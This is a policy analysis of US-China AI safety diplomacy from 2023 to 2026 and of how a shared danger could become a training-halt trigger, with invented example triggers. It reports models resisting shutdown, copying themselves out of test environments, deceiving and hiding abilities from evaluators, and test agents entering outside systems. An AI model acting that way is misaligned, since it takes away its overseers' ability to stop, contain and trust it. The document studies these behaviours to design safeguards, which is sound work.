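When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to start government talks on AI. The White House announced that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that the Chinese account was vaguer and listed AI alongside counter-narcotics and other subjects for cooperation.

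Before the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a senior American official told reporters that the focus was on "how both sides define risk and safety", according to Eva Dou of the Washington Post. This was a modest aim, and the right one for governments whose officials used the same words to mean different things. But the talks did not become a regular series. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

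Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons followed that November. Official engagement on AI safety then stopped until 2026.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official AI talks between China and the United States to resume. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that just before Trump arrived in Beijing, the People's Daily described AI safety as a challenge the two countries shared, alongside climate change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* links Washington's growing interest to the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

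After the summit, the two governments described the result differently. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two countries would work on a protocol and best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China announced an AI dialogue without giving a date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that the United States had not issued a similar statement at the time of writing.

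China had announced a dialogue on AI, and Bessent was describing discussions that had not yet begun. The official announcements do not support reports by some news aggregators that Trump and Xi had signed an AI pact in Beijing. Kimmel found that there were still few details about the dialogue as the next summit approached.

Bessent's protocol would cover who can obtain a model. Terrorists might want one to build a biological weapon and criminals might want one for hacking, so the governments could cooperate on restricting access without agreeing which use was worse. The protocol would not address a model that escaped its developer's control. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended a similar subject a year earlier because documents from both countries stressed preventing the theft of models.

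Trump also said he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. The leaders therefore discussed cyberattacks in Beijing, but as a complaint each government had about the other.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

The weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Treasury led on AI because it already ran the economic talks. This gave AI a senior official and a regular place on the agenda, but it also meant that a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt the AI talks.

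Both governments announced the summit's main results, the dialogue and the incident channel, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) confirms. The summit did not produce a formal agreement limiting AI. China's Foreign Ministry also reported that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could help if a military AI system malfunctioned, although the ministry did not mention AI when discussing it.

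The American and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. Both promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, but neither names weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. The clearest difference is the name of the technology, which China's State Council called "AI" while the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" throughout and announced that both countries had agreed to use the term.

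Neither government explained what would count as an incident. An American company might detect a model copying itself to an outside server and shut the copy down within an hour. Officials could report this as a loss of control or treat it as a failed test that they didn't need to report to China. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

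Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gives a Chinese view of the unfinished work in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian argued that they should first agree on what makes a risk "major" (重大风险) and which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, because later coordination would otherwise be impossible.

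The Chinese state-affiliated account also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if a government failed to report. American officials had gone to Geneva more than two years earlier with a question close to the first of these. Because the question was still open in the Chinese account, there is strong evidence that the governments had not settled what their shared terms meant.

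### Shenzhen and the dialogue due in November

Bessent gave a fuller American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either side could also alert the other directly to serious incidents. The plan did not include a commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

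Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that he opposed global rules that could control or suppress the technology. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are few and voluntary, but a binding halt would be much harder to reconcile with them.

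On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then said, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose one truck to destroy on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second.

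China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not include the military pledge. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Bessent may have accurately described what the leaders said in private, but without a matching Chinese statement, it would be difficult to hold Beijing to the pledge.

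The formal AI dialogue does not appear to have happened by then. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still said it was due that month, and neither government seems to have announced a meeting since.

| Occasion | What the United States reported on AI | What China reported on AI |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI systems | AI as one subject for cooperation |
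| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | The same |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | Coordination on security risks; AI under human control |

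Cyberattacks are missing from these announcements, although they feature prominently in both countries' own documents. Biological and chemical weapons are missing too. Mutual accusations of hacking may explain the omission of cyberattacks, but not of these weapons. Unofficial talks have gone further. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one such dialogue for seven years, discussed shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Officials may also have raised these dangers privately.

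### Narrow talks, a binding agreement or no deal

People who want the talks to stay narrow argue that rivals can cooperate on a technical danger while competing over almost everything else. Siddiqui and colleagues cite US-Soviet cooperation to prevent accidental nuclear detonations during the Cold War. GCSP's article adds that cooperation on civil aviation safety and disease surveillance began with limited, practical measures. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* features Mark MacCarthy of Brookings, who has proposed ways for the United States and China to reduce urgent risks while they compete.

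Supporters of narrow talks don't all choose the same danger. Bessent started with non-state actors. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren want the two governments to cooperate on loss of control, which they consider AI's biggest risk. The governments would first have to agree on what "loss of control" covers. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, and Beall worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon.

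Others want commitments with legal force. In 2023, scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to convince regulators during training that their systems would not cross these lines. A later statement the group issued in Beijing included autonomous replication and deceiving regulators among the red lines. These proposals are much closer to a halt trigger than anything the governments have discussed publicly, but the signatories could not commit their governments.

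A binding agreement can be narrow. Waslekar wants international thresholds that apply only to his four extreme risks. Beijing has favoured a wide agenda and a large forum. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, that the new channel reflected the narrower American approach. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main venue for AI governance, while China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a voice. Including more countries would make an agreement fairer to those that would suffer from an AI disaster they had no part in causing, but it would also slow negotiations, even though only a few countries can train frontier models.

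The doubters think China would use the talks for its own ends or break its promises. Semafor reported that some American critics expected a dialogue to backfire, and that even supporters were wary of trusting Beijing. The division did not follow party lines. Bessent defended the military pledge while warning about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Beijing also has doubts. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article accusing the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump has also revoked Biden's order on AI safety and withdrawn Biden's rules on military AI, so Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the next president would keep an agreement Trump had signed.

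*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) disputes the common assumption that cooperation with Beijing is impossible. Thorbecke notes that Silicon Valley leaders often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although they seem to face the most pressure from one another. If she is right, Washington could address part of the AI race without trusting China.

Distrust matters more for some proposals than for others. If China failed to report an incident through the new channel, the United States would be little worse off than without the channel, as long as it did not treat silence as proof that all was well. But American developers could lose months of progress to a rival if China secretly kept training during a halt. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each side could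 at least see when the other's companies released a model, whereas a training run inside a data centre is much harder to detect.

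## From a shared category to a shared halt trigger

Two official lists that name the same danger are only a starting point for an agreement to stop training. The argument from one to the other has six premises:

1. Both governments name the danger in official texts.
2. They mean the same thing by it.
3. Testers can detect it in a model before the model does harm.
4. Both governments would accept the same threshold.
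5. Their documents show what they would act on.
6. Stopping training would reduce the danger.

If any of these is false for a particular danger, negotiators don't have a usable trigger for it, however prominently both countries list it.

### Naming the same danger

Cyberattack is the easiest case, because both governments emphasised it in their main AI documents of 2026. Loss of control and biological weapons are harder. The nearest current federal text on loss of control is a voluntary accord, and Trump's June order does not mention biological weapons. A sceptic could add that an agreement that relies on risks listed in official documents might lose its basis as suddenly as Biden's list lost its force.

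Both countries would still have a reason to act. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, argues that a non-state actor's AI-assisted biological weapon could be catastrophic for both. Negotiators could also write their own definition into an agreement, so that the definition would no longer depend on the executive order or framework that inspired it.

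### Meaning the same thing by it

Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the two countries are having different arguments about AI. Americans argue about how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. In China the main tension is between speed and control, and the government's immediate concern is whether the spread of AI weakens the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. A Chinese official might think a chatbot was out of control if it discussed politics too freely, while an American official would probably think it was working properly.

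A treaty could define the halt trigger as a list of events that both sides can see in a log, such as a model disabling its shutdown script, even if they worry about those events for different reasons. But the list would leave out any dangerous behaviour that the drafters did not think of.

### Detecting it before harm

Testers may not find a danger in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international agenda published in July 2026, lists assessing loss-of-control risk and building secure infrastructure for evaluations as research priorities, so scientists still regard both as unfinished. A model may also hide an ability when it recognises a test, or gain one later when a user connects it to better tools.

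These problems make a reassuring test result hard to trust. An alarming result is much more informative, because a model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can. A halt trigger depends on alarming results, so it can work with imperfect tests, though it will miss some dangerous models. The rule would also have to treat a refusal to test as an alarming result, because otherwise a company could avoid a halt by not testing.

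The test escapes of 2026 give some support to both views. Developers did discover the behaviour, but only after some of their agents had entered other organisations' systems. Testing for a dangerous ability requires containment that can hold a model that has it.

### Accepting the same threshold

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If everyone must stop on the day the first model crosses the halt threshold, the Chinese developers stop six months behind and stay there. If each developer may train up to the threshold, the Chinese developers can catch up while the Americans are halted.

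Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would also strengthen the suspicion in Chinese state media that American talk of AI safety is a pretext for a blockade.

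Letting each developer advance to the halt trigger would answer the Chinese objection and still stop everyone before the danger. Washington would be trading its lead for safety. Lee notes that Trump said after the September summit that he still intended to outpace China, so he does not seem interested in that trade for now.

### Acting on what the documents say

Naming a danger in voluntary guidance commits a government to almost nothing. Both governments have also recently turned down chances to support restraint. Lee reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. McGuire thinks China has little willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety. Lee adds that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which can put their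 business at risk, than about a future capability threshold.

The two governments, however, turned down a general slowdown, Amodei's proposal for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Under a halt trigger, by contrast, companies could keep training until a specified event occurred, and China would help choose that event. Beijing might therefore consider a conditional stop, but there is little evidence that it would agree to one.

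### Whether a halt would reduce the danger

If a test shows that a model is dangerous, stopping its training would still leave the model on the company's servers, where thieves could steal it and engineers could make it more capable by giving it new tools. Some people therefore prefer to work on other measures. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can still make the race safer, and that the United States has an interest in doing so even without trusting China or sharing frontier models with it.

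A halt would mainly affect the next model, which might be more dangerous than the one that failed the test. It would also give other people time to respond. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) starts from the problem that AI capabilities are advancing faster than most institutions, including governments, can keep up with. During a halt, software companies could fix flaws the model had found, and hospitals could install the fixes. An agreement would also need rules for guarding the existing model.

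The benefit depends on both sides stopping. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman therefore proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other. If one side trained in secret, the other would also understand its rival's models less and less.

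### What 10²⁶ operations means

Governments already use several measures to decide which AI systems need extra attention. The simplest is the amount of computing used in training. Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

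Engineers estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how to adjust. A model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters would therefore reach the line after this many tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 17 trillion

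If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 25,000 chips would complete 10¹⁹ per second and reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 29 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order's threshold was 10²³ operations, which the smaller cluster would pass in less than three hours.

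The total computing used in training has two advantages as a measure. A developer can calculate it before training starts. A run of this size is also far harder to hide than a three-hour run, because it needs a large building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for.

A computing threshold measures the effort used to train a model instead of the danger it poses. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 1.3 × 10²⁵. The new model would be just as dangerous but fall well below the threshold. A huge model trained only to forecast the weather could cross the threshold without threatening anyone. GCSP reports that the Strategic Foresight Group wants any international threshold to change as algorithms improve. Computing is therefore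 a better basis for deciding which models developers must test than when they must stop.

Trump's "covered frontier model" category of June 2026 has the opposite strengths. It relies on an NSA test that measures hacking ability directly, regardless of how much computing produced the model. But a developer can't know the result in advance, and the test could miss a model that excels at designing biological viruses but is bad at hacking.

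### China's five grades

TC260's five grades of risk are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, in SESEC's translation. In version 3.0, TC260 still grades risk by the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and says that countermeasures should match the grade. The grading principles are in Appendix 1.

A draft national standard that TC260 released in July 2026 shows how grading might work. According to China Briefing, a business publication, developers and operators of AI applications would assess how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The strictest result would determine the overall grade. Like the framework, a standard of this type is usually a recommendation that regulators use as a benchmark.

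Grading an application is different from grading a model. If one organisation uses a model to help a few hundred pupils with homework and another uses the same model to run a province's power grid, officials could reasonably give the homework service a low grade and the power grid a major one.

A model in training has no application or users, so officials could assess only its level of intelligence. An extremely dangerous model might not receive a grade until a company planned a product around it, when it would be too late to halt its training. TC260 could solve this by grading a model in training as if someone had already put it to its most dangerous plausible use. The draft standard's rule that the strictest result prevails would suit that approach, but TC260 wrote the rule for applications.

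GCSP claims that TC260's framework has a tier near 10²⁶ operations. This can't refer to Appendix 1 of version 3.0, which TC260 published two months after GCSP's article. The claim fits version 2.0 only if an official chose to treat the amount of computation as a rough guide to a system's intelligence.

The claim may come from version 1.0, where TC260 proposed registering systems with the authorities once their computing and reasoning capacities reached "a certain threshold", according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*. TC260 did not specify the threshold. An American negotiator who expected the Chinese side to have already adopted 10²⁶ would probably be wrong.

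| Tool | What officials consider | When they can know it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110's reporting line (revoked) | Computing operations used in training | Before training starts | The developer reports to the government |
| Covered frontier model (2026) | Hacking ability on a classified test | Once a model can take the test | The developer may offer the government early access |
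| Framework 1.0's registration proposal | Computing and reasoning capacity, with no figure | Not specified | The system's details go on record with the authorities |
| TC260's five grades | Application, level of intelligence and scale | Once someone plans a use | Countermeasures that match the grade |

None of these tools leads to a training halt, mainly because the two governments designed them for other purposes. Biden wanted information about powerful models, Trump wanted time to repair software before a release, and TC260 wants companies to choose suitable safeguards for their products. Someone would also need the legal power to order a halt, and these documents give that power to neither TC260 nor the NSA's director.

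### How developers turn a category into a test

Developers and research laboratories have gone further than governments in defining dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks, none of them Chinese. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

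Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was the only Chinese developer among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A leading Chinese company has therefore accepted the principle of a halt, but 18 months later the institute could not find the thresholds that were supposed to trigger it.

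The most detailed Chinese thresholds come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. Their framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risks. According to the laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment after crossing a yellow line, and suspend development, deployment or both after crossing a red line.

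The laboratory tested models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and for manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. In 2025, it found that no model had crossed a red line, but some reasoning models had crossed the yellow lines for deception and self-replication. It could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

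American developers use similar categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was expanding its framework to include harmful manipulation in its Critical Capability Levels. Laboratories in both countries therefore test for manipulation, although their governments agree much less about this danger.

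The Shanghai red line also has an American counterpart. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model that reached its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. That exception is understandable for a company facing competitors, but it would be a loophole in a treaty, because one violation could release every other party from its obligations.

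Most of these thresholds are verbal descriptions, such as giving a novice significant help with a weapon, which two laboratories could interpret differently. The institute found more exact figures at Elon Musk's xAI, which aimed to have its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI also aimed to keep the model's dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

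Exact numbers are easier to check, but they can still be poor triggers. If a model answered just under 5% of restricted questions, a person who tried 20 versions of the same question would get at least one answer about 64% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would also meet xAI's target. The biology test measures only refusals, which other people can remove with further training.

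### Four candidate triggers

The four triggers below are invented, and their numbers are illustrative. If any one of them is met, the developer must stop training the model, and developers in both countries must not train a more capable one until the two governments agree on safeguards.

**Biological weapons.** "In a joint trial of 200 novices, those using the model complete an agreed harmless laboratory task at least twice as often as those using only the internet."

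Both governments have named the danger, and testing models on a harmless task avoids revealing dangerous instructions. They agree less on which test result should trigger a halt, since Chinese evaluators have tended to check whether a model produces forbidden content rather than how much it would help someone cause harm.

Even 200 people may be too few. If 10 of the 100 internet users and 20 of the 100 model users succeeded, the difference would be ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points, so the developer could plausibly argue that the result was luck. A larger trial would take longer, and the model might improve in the meantime. Testers could use written questions as a quick screen and require training to pause during the trial if the model's answers were good enough.

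**Cyberattack.** "The model breaks into more than 60 of 100 jointly built dummy networks without human help."

This is close to what the NSA's test probably measures, though the NSA has not published its method. Chinese experts also test for cyber risks. Concordia AI reports that CAICT found most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. That evaluation measured safeguards rather than skill, so the two sides would have to agree to test models with their refusals removed.

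They would also have to limit retries. A model that could break into 65% of such networks on average would score 60 or lower about one time in six by chance. If its developer could take the test twice and report the lower score, it would avoid the halt nearly a third of the time. The joint team would also need new networks for each test, because a developer could train its next model on the old ones.

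A halt trigger for loss of control could read, "In more than 1 of 100 runs, the model prevents its own shutdown after testers have told it to allow the shutdown, or copies itself to a machine outside its permitted environment."

On loss of control, the two sides are closest to agreeing on the warning sign. TC260's boxed note describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, and the six American companies promised that their models would not enter systems in unintended ways. Concordia AI already publishes trends in loss-of-control safety. In May 2026, it said that loss-of-control safety had stagnated while safeguards against misuse had improved.

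The threshold is hard to set. OpenAI's o3, which resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, would have met this one, and few officials would have wanted to stop frontier training because of o3. Raising the limit to 10 in 100 would exempt o3 but also let a far more capable model resist nine times without triggering a halt. The limit might have to fall as models become more capable, since a weak model that resists is easy to stop. A developer could also cheat by training its model to accept shutdown only in this test, so testers would need to keep the exact tasks secret.

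**Military use.** "In 100 simulated crises, the model orders a nuclear launch at least once without human authorisation."

This turns the Lima statement, a rule about how governments use AI, into something testers can check in a data centre. The statement gives the two countries a shared hazard, although it is outside their civilian risk lists. But the statement concerns who makes the decision in a real command system, and neither government has agreed that a model's behaviour in a game is evidence about that. A model might launch because it detected that the scenario was a game in which nobody would die.

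Halting training doesn't fit the danger either. If a model launched missiles in a simulation, the obvious remedy would be to keep it away from real missiles. Stopping all training of more capable models would also halt work on coding assistants and medical research because of a use both governments have already said they do not want.

| Candidate trigger | Same hazard? | Same sign? | Same threshold? | Same response? |
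|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | Yes, though the newest main texts give it less attention | Partly: uplift in US texts, often forbidden content in Chinese tests | No: neither side has set a figure | No: testing and DNA screening; data exclusion and end-use controls |
| Unaided hacking | Yes | Partly: skill in the US test, agents' conduct and safeguards in China | No: the US figure is secret and China has none | No: early access for the US government; better restraints and defences in China |
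| Shutdown resistance or self-copying | Partly: a numbered Chinese risk, but only a voluntary accord on the US side | Mostly: both describe behaviour that logs can show | No: neither side has set a rate | No: companies fix the problem; people keep an off switch |
| Unauthorised launch in a simulation | Partly: the Lima statement, outside the risk lists | No: the statement is about who decides | No | No: the statement has no response to a breach |

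The first three triggers would be much easier to accept if they required a report instead of a halt. In September 2026, Bessent proposed a safety notification mechanism to Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026). GCSP's article suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours for serious incidents. Chinese officials could adapt TC260's emergency guideline, which Concordia AI says already covers how to grade AI security incidents. A developer would have to report a score of 61 on the dummy networks within 72 hours but could keep training. The two governments would start to build a shared record of test results, which they could later use to choose a threshold for halting.
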